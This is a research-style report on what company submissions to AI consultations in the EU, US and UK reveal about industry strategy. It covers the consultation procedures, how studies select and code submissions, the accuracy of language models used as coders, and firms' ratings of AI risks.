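# What industry submissions to AI consultations reveal about company strategy

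## What AI consultations are and why firms answer them

In a consultation, a government or standards body invites written views before it settles a law, policy or piece of guidance. Usually anyone may respond, including companies, trade associations (which write on behalf of member firms), charities, universities, public authorities and private citizens. Each response is called a submission, though US agencies call it a comment. Since 2020, officials in Brussels, Washington and London have consulted repeatedly on artificial intelligence, and many companies have responded. Their submissions are among the few public documents in which a firm addresses a regulator at length and under its own name.

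How much a submission can reveal depends on how the consultation is run. A company answering fixed questions within four weeks about a law already in force writes something quite different from one responding to an open invitation before any draft exists.

### The EU AI Act and NIST

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists four levels of risk for systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The Act's main obligations apply to the next level, high-risk systems, such as software that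 sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A third group has lighter duties, and the Act does not regulate the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or because it is used in one of the sensitive fields listed in an annex to the Act.

The Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, proposed the Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. In June 2026 the Council, where member governments sit, gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the high-risk rules and added the ninth ban. That ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

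NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods and technical standards, and has no power to fine AI companies. In 2020 Congress told it to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The resulting AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, gives guidance on how organisations can identify, measure and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. The framework is not legally binding, but firms have reason to care about its wording because customers can require it in contracts and legislatures can refer to it in statutes.

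### What officials must do with the answers

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) sets rules for the Commission's own staff. They must hold a public consultation for most initiatives that need an impact assessment. The consultation is a web questionnaire open to everyone, normally for twelve weeks. Staff publish the contributions with a factual summary, as a rule within eight weeks of closing, and must later publish a "synopsis report" on how, and how far, they took the views into account. They do not have to reply to respondents individually. Once the Commission has adopted a legislative proposal, it accepts feedback for at least another eight weeks. Officials then summarise that feedback in a letter to the Parliament and the Council, and may not add any assessment of their own.

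A targeted consultation addresses defined groups, and the department in charge is fully responsible for how it runs. The department may limit it to invited participants if it discloses whom it chose and by what criteria. The Commission has used targeted consultations for guidelines on the AI Act, and these consultations leave little room for change. When the European Commission (2024) consulted on the Act's bans and its definition of an AI system, it gave respondents four weeks and an English-only form. It told them that the legal concepts were already settled and asked for practical examples.

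The European Commission has since loosened these rules. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), published in April, it committed to trying to consult the public only once on each initiative, allowed itself to shorten the twelve-week consultation period by up to six weeks when other consultations run alongside, and set out when urgent files may depart from the usual standards. It also acknowledged that it had already used urgency procedures for several simplification proposals. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) objected that the changes risk making consultation duties based on the EU treaties discretionary. The consultations discussed here opened before the change.

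US law sets strict requirements for one kind of consultation, notice and comment, and almost none for the others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Courts enforce that duty and may strike down a rule if the agency leaves a significant objection unanswered. A request for information, or RFI, is an open call for views, usually made before any draft exists, and the agency need not answer what it receives. Nor does NIST have to answer comments on its drafts of voluntary guidance, though it does publish them. Its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* page lists comments by sender, including Amazon Web Services and the Innocence Project.

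The White House's 2025 request for views on an AI Action Plan was also an RFI. It followed an executive order and shared its aims of sustaining American "dominance" in AI and sparing private innovation unnecessarily burdensome requirements. NITRD, the government office that ran it, published 10,068 responses (*Comments Received in Response to*, 2025). A company that replied with a list of burdens to remove was answering the question it was asked, so the list is limited evidence of that company's priorities.

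In the UK, the firmest duties come from the courts. Monckton Chambers' *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (2023), a barristers' briefing, lists the four requirements that the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. Officials must consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and take the product of the consultation "conscientiously" into account. As the briefing's title indicates, these duties apply only to specific proposals that affect rights, so a loose call for ideas may not trigger them. Under the Cabinet Office's *Consultation Principles 2018*, which have no legal force, departments should also report how many responses they received, explain how these informed the policy, and publish their reply within twelve weeks or give a reason for the delay.

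The UK Chancellor and two colleagues told all ministers in a letter of 7 September, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), that there is "no general duty of consultation". They said formal consultation should happen only where a statute requires it, where not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. After an earlier Cabinet Office statement to the same effect, the Consultation Institute agreed in *What replaces consultation by default?* (2026) that consultations with no bearing on a decision should end, but complained that the government had not defined what would replace them. Both UK consultations on AI covered here predate this change in policy.

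### The consultations and the texts they fed

| Consultation | Dates | Procedure | Resulting or intended text | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU White Paper on AI | February–June 2020 | Public consultation | AI Act, proposed 2021, published July 2024 | Binding |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021–September 2022, in several rounds | RFI, then comments on a concept paper and two drafts | Framework 1.0, January 2023 | Voluntary |
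| UK white paper on AI regulation | March–June 2023 | Government consultation | Principles for existing regulators to apply | No statutory force |
| EU guidelines on banned practices and the definition of an AI system | 13 November–11 December 2024 | Targeted consultation | Two sets of guidelines, February 2025 | Guidance on binding articles |
| UK copyright and AI | December 2024–February 2025 | Government consultation | Options for changing copyright law on AI training | None until legislation |
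| US AI Action Plan | 6 February–15 March 2025 | RFI | Plan, July 2025 | Policy programme; no direct duties on firms |
| EU high-risk AI systems | June–July 2025 | Targeted consultation | Guidelines on classification and obligations | Guidance on binding articles |
| EU Digital Omnibus | September–October 2025; feedback on the proposal into 2026 | Call for evidence, then feedback | Amending regulation, June 2026 | Binding |

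Two of the exercises ended in binding law. The 2020 consultation took place a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, *AI Regulation in the European Union*, 2023), so respondents were commenting on a law that nobody had yet drafted. By the time the Commission submitted the Omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the Act was already law, and firms could ask for changes to specific articles. None of the US exercises in the table used notice and comment, but the procedure still matters because researchers who study American comments on AI often pool proposed rules with RFIs, as Tran and colleagues do.

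### What a submission contains

Submissions can contain scores on closed questions, free text, and proposed wording. The Dutch interior ministry's response to the 2024 EU questionnaire, submitted for the whole central government, shows how these fit together. Respondents first rated from 1 to 10 how much each of seven elements in the AI Act's definition of an AI system needed clarifying, and the Dutch scores ran from 5 to 10. They then had 1,500 characters, perhaps 250 words, to explain their answers. The ministry used part of that space to give its own interpretation of "autonomy", which was that no human takes part while the system is producing its output.

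The next question asked for examples of software outside the definition. The Commission mentioned logistic regression, an old statistical technique that lenders use to score borrowers, as an unclear case. The Dutch answer exempted rules defined only by humans, but not rules that carry weights from a logistic regression. This is a point of interpretation for a government, but a bank has a direct interest in it because it decides whether a credit model falls under the AI Act. A bank's answer to the same question should be read with that interest in mind.

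Scores allow direct comparison between respondents, but only on the questions that officials chose to ask. Free text shows what a respondent raised unprompted, especially in the position papers that firms may attach to EU questionnaires or upload as their whole comment in the US. Proposed wording is the most specific, because the firm names a passage and supplies the sentence it would like to see there. Confidential information is scarce in all three. The Commission warned respondents in 2024 to leave it out because submissions may become public, so companies are likely to share their most sensitive evidence some other way, if at all.

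### What a firm can gain

The simplest reason firms answer is to supply facts. Officials drafting a requirement to test or document AI systems need to know what testing costs and which tests exist, and developers know this best. A firm that provides the figures may avoid an unworkable rule, and it also chooses which figures the officials see.

Whether a product counts as high-risk, and from what date, can matter more to its maker than any single obligation. For example, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. It also exempted products under the EU's machinery regulation from the direct application of the AI Act. These changes affected who must meet the high-risk requirements and when,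 but not the requirements themselves.

A submission can also build a legal record. In a US notice-and-comment proceeding, the agency must address objections on file, and a firm that later sues can point to its own. A court may refuse to hear the argument from a company that stayed silent. UK respondents have a weaker version of this tool, since a court can review whether officials conscientiously considered responses. An RFI offers almost none of this. Comments on the NIST framework or the AI Action Plan could persuade officials, but they could not lay the groundwork for a lawsuit over a rule, because no rule had been proposed.

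Finally, a firm may be writing for readers outside the government. Investors can check its submission for signs that management expects heavy compliance costs. Rivals can read the submission too, and a company that already runs an expensive safety programme may ask for a rule that would cost its competitors more. A firm that doesn't want its name on an unpopular request can have a trade association make it.

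### Capture, expert advice and institutional filtering

When a final text closely matches what companies requested, the most familiar explanation is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In consultations, it may take the form of what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume and technical complexity of their submissions. Tran and colleagues also relay an argument specific to AI, that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Stronger evidence would be a text that moved towards firms' positions where their arguments were weak, or where officials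 set aside good contrary evidence.

Expert advice can produce the same match innocently. Tallberg and colleagues note that AI regulation gives technology companies an informational advantage, and a regulator who learns from a company that a requirement is technically impossible ought to change it. On this account, influence depends on the quality of the evidence, whoever supplies it, and officials should be able to justify each change without reference to the firm that asked for it. But advice can be both accurate and self-serving. A company may report its compliance costs truthfully and omit the harm that the rule would prevent. Tran and colleagues borrow a relevant distinction from science policy: an "issue advocate" brings evidence that narrows the choice to a favoured option, while an "honest broker" brings evidence that widens it.

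Institutional filtering explains which demands survive by how laws are drafted. Laws consist of duties that someone can inspect and enforce, so demands survive when officials can write them in that form. An inspector can check whether a provider has kept a system's logs for six months, but a plea that AI should respect human dignity gives an inspector nothing to check. Companies employ lawyers who write concrete requests, so filtering could favour them even if officials gave their interests no extra weight. It would equally favour a trade union or a consumer group that asked for something as concrete. If officials drop a well-drafted demand from a charity and keep a vague one from industry, filtering cannot explain the choice, but capture could.

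## Collecting submissions and coding what they ask for

To find out what industry asked for in a consultation, a researcher has to gather the submissions, decide which respondents count as industry, and sort their arguments into categories that can be counted. Studies of AI consultations have made these choices differently, which affects their results.

### Where the submissions are

Most US agencies post the comments they receive on Regulations.gov, a federal website, but some with heavy traffic, such as the Federal Communications Commission, run their own systems. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and had to write software for 16 separate systems. They got usable text from only about 71% of the comments, because they could not access some records and the software could not read some PDFs. The rate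 was lowest for NIST, at 43%.

Tran and colleagues selected comments by topic, searching the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From 208 results they kept 40 dockets (agency files on individual proceedings) at ten agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Requiring a response may exclude some cases of successful influence, because a docket could end without one if companies persuade an agency not to act. Agencies had not published 146 of the comments, so the team requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records.

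EU submissions can be harder to get. The Commission normally publishes consultation responses on its "Have Your Say" website, but it told respondents to its 2024 questionnaire on general-purpose AI only that their contributions might become public. In January 2025 the London-based law scholar Michael Veale filed a request for all of them, *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. Officials first asked for his postal address, then told him that since December 2024 they no longer accepted requests from non-EU citizens. The responsible department processed the request anyway, and Veale narrowed it to 15 documents, including contributions from public authorities and three named organisations, one of them the trade association DigitalEurope. The files came without the attachments respondents had uploaded, which Veale said often contained the entire substance of the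 response. A researcher relying on such files would see which boxes respondents ticked but little of their argument. Veale appealed in September 2025.

Few organisations seem to mind having their details published. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote for the Commission, covers the late 2024 questionnaire on the definition of AI and the banned practices. Of the respondents, 46% agreed to publish both the organisation's details and the name of the person answering, and another 39% agreed to publish only the organisation's details.

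### What each study discarded

A raw collection of submissions contains test entries, blank forms, accidental duplicates and the same letter sent by hundreds of people. Under *Stakeholder consultation* (2023), a chapter of the European Commission's toolbox, ten or more identical sets of answers normally count as a campaign, unless a short questionnaire with thousands of respondents makes coincidence likely. Commission staff analyse campaign responses separately and report how many people took part. They must also record why they removed any response and publish the number removed.

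Copies are rarely exact, so Tran and colleagues looked for near-duplicates within each docket. They measured Indel similarity, 1 − d/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of two texts in characters and d is the number of characters one must insert or delete to turn one text into the other. They removed pairs scoring above 0.90, which for two 1,000-character letters means fewer than 200 insertions and deletions. In one such pair, an animator and a small-business owner had sent the same protest about AI and copyright with the personal details changed.

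The team dropped these letters because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. For a study of company strategy, copies are worth keeping and marking. When four firms submit the same paragraph, a trade association or law firm may have drafted it, in which case the copying is evidence of coordination. Submissions have to be compared paragraph by paragraph to detect this, because two 20-page submissions that share only one page have a whole-document similarity far below the 0.90 threshold.

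Tran and colleagues removed every comment shorter than two pages because earlier work suggested that such comments seldom have much substance. This excluded 10,452 of their 13,698 comments. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and most of the others were brief form comments. After they also removed campaign comments, unreadable files and supplementary material, 2,664 comments remained. The length rule suits their study, which was about citations. In a study of positions, it would exclude most of the public but keep most organisations with the staff to write at length.

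Tallberg and colleagues instead filtered submissions to the EU's 2020 consultation by who had sent them. Of 1,216 contributions, they removed 460 with no information about the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. They excluded citizens because their question concerned organisations. The anonymous group is more troubling, since it is the largest cut and nobody knows how many companies are in it. Foreign companies stayed in if they reported an EU location, as Fujitsu of Japan did with its Belgian one, so one multinational could be kept and a similar one removed. Because some respondents skipped questions, the main statistical models used between 404 and 419 responses.

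By contrast, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) removed only 485 of 10,068 responses to the US AI Action Plan request, after a language model flagged those with no meaningful policy input. One of these said that AI had "no place in the future of America". Carvão and colleagues explain that they were not judging such views, only setting aside comments that offered nothing constructive or actionable. But wanting no AI at all is a position on AI policy, and this kind of filter removes blunt opposition more readily than polite support.

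| Study | Consultation | Collected | Kept | Main reasons for removal | Where trade associations went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallberg and colleagues | EU White Paper on AI, 2020 | 1,216 | 505 (42%) | Unidentified, outside the EU, private citizen | Business |
| Tran and colleagues | 40 US dockets | 13,698 | 2,664 (19%) | Under two pages | A group of their own |
| Carvão and colleagues | US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | 9,583 (95%) | No policy content | Civil society |

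The two US collections probably overlap, because Tran and colleagues also downloaded comments from NITRD, which ran the Action Plan request. Comparing findings from the two therefore means comparing very different selections from partly the same set of comments.

### Who answers, and who counts as industry

People and organisations choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the submissions are not a representative sample of the public. In the EU's late 2024 questionnaire, CEPS counted 47.2% of respondents as industry: 20.9% were industry organisations, 15.1% providers of AI systems and 11.2% deployers (organisations that use them). Citizens made up 5.74%, or about 22 of some 380 respondents. CEPS describes industry as heavily over-represented.

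The count is approximate because respondents picked their own category, and 13.3% picked "Others". A public hospital that uses diagnostic software could reasonably have ticked "deployer", and a consultancy working for AI companies could have ticked "Others". A high industry share is not always a distortion. The Commission's guidance notes that when a proposal affects one narrow industry, the respondents may include nearly every manufacturer concerned. The guidance does rule out treating the total as a vote. It advises staff to split percentages by type of respondent, always give the number of responses behind them, and generally avoid percentages when there are fewer than 100 responses.

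*Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents also varied significantly and linked this to outreach and consultation design. In Australia, 36% of respondents were individuals and 23.7% were firms. For the EU, Tallberg and colleagues report that researchers disagree on whether the Commission has reduced bias towards business, and that some find the bias worst on technical subjects that get little public attention. AI is technical but has had plenty of public attention. Tallberg and colleagues could not measure the bias in their own data because nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI.

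Firms can also appear more than once. In the CEPS data, 18.36% of respondents, about 70, answered on behalf of other organisations. A company is represented three times if it files its own response and belongs to two associations that also file, and a thousand small firms may be represented by a single association's response. The number of submissions therefore doesn't measure how many firms hold a view or their economic weight. Linking associations to their members would help, though membership alone doesn't show that a firm agreed with everything its association submitted.

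Carvão and colleagues sorted the responses into three groups. "Big Tech" was a fixed list of 16 companies, from OpenAI and Microsoft to Uber and Lockheed Martin. "Small Tech" held 249 responses from other technology companies and venture capital firms. The remaining 9,318 responses went to "Civil Society", which included individuals, charities, universities and governments, but also every trade association and every large company outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing. The paper's written definition of Big Tech includes Apple and Nvidia, but the list given to the model omitted both, so a comment from either would have gone to Small Tech.

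For example, the software company ServiceNow and the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson both asked for standards that were "voluntary—rather than compulsory", but ServiceNow counts as industry and Johnson & Johnson as civil society.

Counting trade associations and companies outside technology as civil society can affect the industry figure much more than the civil society figure. Suppose, for illustration, that they sent 300 of the 9,318 civil society responses, and that 60% of the 265 technology responses, 20% of those 300 and 10% of the rest favoured speed and deregulation. With the responses grouped as they are now, support would be 60% in industry and 10.3% in civil society. Moving the 300 into the industry group would lower industry support to 39% and civil society support to 10%. The industry figure changes more because the 300 outnumber the 265 responses already in that group, whereas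 they are a small share of the civil society group. Under other assumptions, the industry figure could rise instead.

So the large-scale comparison is between technology companies and everybody else, most of whom were probably private individuals, and it cannot support a claim about business as a whole. The close reading of 45 submissions is more useful here because it separated six industry associations and three non-technology companies from the advocacy groups and universities. In that reading, the associations tended to reflect the thinking of established technology companies, which is a good reason not to count them as civil society.

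Official categories can mislead in the same way. *Mining EU consultations through AI*, by Di Porto and colleagues, compared the text of 830 responses to three EU proposals, including the AI Act, using one method based on shared words and another based on similar meaning. Responses from small and medium-sized companies, which the Commission groups together, had low similarity to one another in all three consultations under both methods. If officials report a single opinion for such a group, a position can look like the majority's when it is not. Responses with low textual similarity can still agree, though. Two small firms could ask for the same exemption, one writing about dental scanners and the other about recruitment software. The finding is a reason to read the individual responses before summarizing the group's position.

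### Scores, hand coding and word counts

The simplest way to code positions is to use respondents' own ratings. Tallberg and colleagues used answers on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). They averaged the answers to six questions about concerns, such as whether AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights or take actions that nobody can explain. They also averaged the answers on six possible legal requirements, including good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. They used regression to compare business with other groups and test whether the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

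The method covers hundreds of organisations writing in many languages, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But a high score doesn't show what a firm means by the principle it supports. Two firms may both rate human oversight 5 out of 5, one meaning that an employee reviews a monthly report and the other that a person approves every decision. Scores also can't record objections to the questions. Thales, the French aerospace company, complained in its free text that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities". Tallberg and colleagues quote this as an example of their general finding that business is less worried about AI, but it is also a complaint about the questionnaire.

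In hand coding, people read each text and assign categories from a written codebook. To check the result, researchers have several people code the same material and calculate kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. When four members of Tran's team marked citations in six comments, their kappa was 0.71 for where each citation began and ended and 1.00 for what kind it was. Human coders can handle irony, conditions and legal detail, but they are slow, which is why Carvão and colleagues could closely read only 45 of 10,068 responses.

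Political scientists tried to get around this limit by counting words. Wordfish, a widely used program, places documents on a line between two sides of a debate without the researcher having to define the sides. It assumes that the expected count of word j in document i is exp(aᵢ + bⱼ + wⱼpᵢ). Here a adjusts for long documents and b for common words, w is how strongly a word separates the two sides, and p is the document's position, which the researcher wants to estimate. If some submissions repeat "burden" and "competitiveness" while others repeat "rights" and "redress", the program will place the two groups apart on the line.

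Heike Klüver brought this approach to EU lobbying in 2009. An early test on one case found that the results of hand coding correlated highly with those of Wordfish and of Wordscores, a related program that starts from reference texts with known positions. Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, argued that position papers sent to the Commission do not fit the method's assumptions well. They coded the submissions to one consultation, on carbon dioxide emissions from cars, both by computer and by hand. The two sets of positions matched only to a limited extent and led to different findings about which groups had lobbied successfully.

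Klüver replied in the same issue of the journal with *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research* (2015). She considered each objection and concluded that none prevents researchers from using the technique, which she noted had made possible the largest study of its kind at the time. Bunea and Ibenskas returned to the subject in *Estimating Interest Groups' Policy Positions through Content Analysis* (2016), where they compared the validity, reliability and cost of automated and human coding. They argued that the choice between the two should depend on the topic, the research question and the documents.

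Klüver can be right that the method is usable and Bunea and Ibenskas right that it failed on cars, because each side compared it with hand coding on a single consultation. Neither comparison shows how the method performs on other consultations. AI consultations look like a hard case. Wordfish treats differences in vocabulary as differences in position, and a bank writing about credit scoring shares few words with a manufacturer writing about medical devices, even if both want the same deadline postponed. Short answers add to the problem, because a text of 1,500 characters has very few words to count. Anyone who uses scaling on these documents should first hand code a sample from the same consultation. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a master's thesis at Lund University, applied computer-assisted text analysis to the AI Act consultation, partly because interviewing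 the lobbyists under study might have influenced the outcome.

Topic models find sets of words that tend to occur together and measure how much of each set a document contains. An analyst can use one to learn that 200 submissions discuss open-source software without reading them all. But the model does not distinguish a firm that wants an exemption for open-source software from a charity that wants the exemption abolished, so a person still has to read the passages.

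### Language models as coders

Language models can classify comments by position as well as topic, and most large studies of consultations since 2025 have used one. Carvão and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to assign each comment to one of the three groups and to up to two of six "worldviews", such as Accelerationist or Safety Advocate. They had first compared Gemini's labels with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the labels matched about 99% of the time for institution type and about 85% for worldview.

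The 99% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If the comments in that test had the same mix as the final collection, where 97% fell into one group, two models assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 95% of the time. One per cent of 9,583 is also 96 comments, a large number beside the 265 from technology companies. The 85% agreement on worldviews measures whether two models gave the same label, and models with similar training can make the same mistake. After the comparison, the researchers rewrote the instructions to handle ambiguous cases, so the 85% was not measured with the prompt that produced the published labels.

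Tran and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 101 documents in which they had labelled 4,813 pieces of citation text by hand. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that were correct) and recall (the share of real items the model found). F1 ranged from 0.70 for authors' affiliations to 0.89 for their names, with citations between 0.81 and 0.86. The weak result on affiliations matters most to anyone studying companies. About a quarter of the affiliations extracted were wrong, and the model missed about a third of the real ones. To reduce these errors, the team took names and affiliations from official records where they existed and from the text otherwise.

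Another of their checks needs to be read with the same care. A second model sorted sources that simple rules could not classify, and 620 of the 623 results checked by hand were correct. But the researchers had kept only the half of cases in which the model reported high confidence and had coded the rest themselves, so the score applies only to the easier half. This division of labour is sensible, and other studies could copy it.

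All these checks assume that there is one right answer. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when there may be several. They gave four language models 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in the federal food-aid programme, with five versions of the instructions. On whether a commenter supported or opposed the rule, each model matched hand labels for 150 comments between 93% and 96% of the time on average. But the models differed in how they classified the main argument. One sorted the comments into 137 themes on average and another into 237.

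The researchers compared the lists of themes using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two lists share by the total number of distinct labels across them. Runs of the same model with different instructions scored 0.13, and runs of different models scored 0.03. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference is only in wording, since "food access" and "access to food" count as different labels. The deep disagreements disappeared when the models were given a list of 17 categories written by experts. The researchers argue that the list suppressed these disagreements, because a comment that made several arguments now had to fit one category.

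Models reliably code whether a company supports or opposes regulation, but this is often the least informative part of its answer, since many firms support regulation in general while asking for specific changes. Those changes and the reasons for them matter more, and the choice of model can alter how they are coded. Running two or three models and reading the comments on which they differ is a simple precaution, but agreement among the models doesn't guarantee that they are right. In a trial with 40 comments, a human reader shown the models' labels often revised their own to a reading that none of the models had offered.

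Requiring the model to quote its source removes some of the risk. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a model to process 4,322 submissions on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, and required at least one verbatim quote for each topic it extracted. They found 99.1% of the quotes in the original paragraphs. The model could also propose its own topics, and 11.4% of the extracted items fell outside the seven topics fixed in advance, including age verification and censorship by payment companies. The match rate is evidence that the model rarely invented quotes, but it is little evidence that the model labelled them correctly. Readers can check any label in seconds by reading the quote attached to it.

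Linking a request to the passage it targets is harder still. Spangher and colleagues extracted 13.6 million claims from comments and matched them to individual provisions in proposed and final rules. Their matching model reached an F1 of 0.69 overall but scored below 0.1 at six agencies with very few known matches to test on. A larger model then made the final decision on likely pairs. When people checked 50 labels from each of the eleven steps, 95% were correct. A study of one AI consultation should still check the matching on that agency's own documents, because a good average can hide very poor results at a single agency.

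The same team asked language models to write their own comments on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback aligned with points that real commenters had made. Most models agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. This is indirect evidence, since writing a comment is a different task from coding one. But it is a reason to be wary of asking a model what a submission implies, or which points in a large set matter most, because the model's own leanings could influence its answer.

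### One sentence coded two ways

The AI company Anthropic wrote in its response on the Action Plan that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks".

Anthropic's sentence could be coded under either of two worldviews that Carvão and colleagues defined for their model. A Safety Advocate wants to minimise catastrophic risks and put safeguards in place before deployment, which fits the testing requirement. A National Security Hawk treats AI as a strategic asset and worries about defence and adversaries, which fits the reason given for the testing. Carvão and colleagues quote the sentence under Safety Advocates but discuss the company under both headings. If Anthropic is coded as a Safety Advocate, it is almost alone among large technology companies, but if it is coded as a Hawk,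 it joins Amazon and Microsoft, and an analyst might report that the industry agrees on national security. Because the Big Tech group has only 16 companies, changing one company's main label shifts the group's percentages by about six points.

Coding by demand means recording who must do what, and how binding the requirement is. Anthropic's sentence is coded as a compulsory duty on AI developers, including Anthropic, to test for national security risks. Amazon, writing on the same theme, asks for more investment in AI infrastructure for government and classified use, which places no duty on a company. The apparent agreement among the Hawks therefore disappears. ServiceNow is now the useful comparison with Anthropic, because its standards also cover testing but it wants them to be voluntary. The two firms disagree on whether the law should require testing.

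Coders have to decide how to record conditional demands, such as support for mandatory testing if the evidence justifies it. A coder who ignores the condition will record support for mandatory testing, while one who includes it will record support that depends on evidence, without knowing who would decide that the evidence was sufficient. Recording the condition in a separate column takes a few seconds per submission and lets later readers count the statement either way.

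## Identifying the risks that firms concede

After recording what each company asks for, a researcher can look for concessions, which are statements accepting that some risk of AI is real. Such statements are common and often commit the firm to little. Almost any company will agree that criminals could misuse AI, but far fewer will agree that the law should require companies to address that risk.

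### A three-step test

How much a firm concedes depends on whether it names a harm, whether it accepts that the harm needs a legal rule and not just a voluntary standard, and whether that rule would bind the firm itself. For example, a maker of recruitment software names a harm if it writes that biased software can shut people out of jobs. If it adds that employers should have to audit such software, it accepts a rule for its customers. It accepts a rule for itself only if it agrees that makers must test the software before selling it.

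A rule that binds a firm may be little burden if the firm already does what the rule requires. Firms also propose duties for themselves that don't address a harm. In its response to the 2025 US Action Plan request, OpenAI (2025) suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute", or computing power. This requirement would bind OpenAI, but OpenAI does not concede any risk by proposing it.

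### What business rated as important in 2020

The EU's 2020 consultation gives the broadest evidence on the first two questions, because hundreds of organisations rated the same concerns and possible legal requirements. Tallberg and colleagues found that business scored lower than NGOs on concern about AI (3.92 against 4.60) and on the stringency of the rules they wanted (4.18 against 4.72). The differences between business and the other groups are statistically significant on both measures. The scores for single questions below are sums of coefficients from the paper's appendix.

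| Item rated from 1 to 5 | Business | Academics | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of six concerns** | 3.92 | 4.39 | 4.60 |
| AI may breach fundamental rights | 4.30 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| AI may lead to discrimination | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.75 |
| AI may endanger safety | 4.02 | 4.26 | 4.64 |
| AI may act in ways nobody can explain | 3.84 | 4.44 | 4.48 |
| AI is not always accurate | 3.57 | 4.15 | 4.29 |
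| AI may make compensation harder to obtain | 3.55 | 4.11 | 4.52 |
| **Average of six requirements** | 4.18 | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| Clear liability and safety rules | 4.36 | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| Information on a system's purpose | 4.26 | 4.49 | 4.76 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4.25 | 4.52 | 4.66 |
| Quality of training data | 4.12 | 4.58 | 4.73 |
| Keeping records and data | 4.11 | 4.42 | 4.58 |
| Human oversight | 4.05 | 4.60 | 4.80 |

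The appendix compares each group's ratings with those of academics. Among the concerns, business differed most on unexplained actions (0.60 lower), inaccuracy (0.58) and compensation (0.56). Among the requirements, it differed most on human oversight (0.55) and training data (0.46). The widest gap between business and NGOs, almost a full point, is on compensation. Explanation, accuracy and compensation all bear on how well a seller's product works and who pays when it fails, so it is not surprising that sellers worried about them less. Business rated discrimination and fundamental rights highest among the concerns.

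Technology companies and their associations scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, a difference significant only at the 10% level. They wanted rules about as strict (4.06 against 4.22, a gap that chance could easily produce). Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies may value a predictable legal environment even though they see less danger.

The gap between business and other organisations also varied by country. Tallberg and colleagues scored the strength of each country's commercial AI sector from 0 to 10, using measures such as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding. From the bottom to the top of that scale, the predicted concern of a business falls from about 4.1 to 3.8 while that of other organisations rises, so the gap grows from roughly 0.3 points to 0.9. The gap in how strict they want rules to be grows from about 0.2 to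 0.8, but that estimate is not significant at the 5% level, so the evidence for a country effect is weaker there.

High scores are still weak evidence of what a firm would accept in practice. The average across all groups was 4.3 for concern and 4.5 for rules, so most respondents had little room to express a stronger view, which compresses the differences between them. A company could also give all six requirements a 5 without choosing between them or saying what it would spend to meet them. If it expected the law to cover only other companies' products, it could do so without expecting to pay for compliance.

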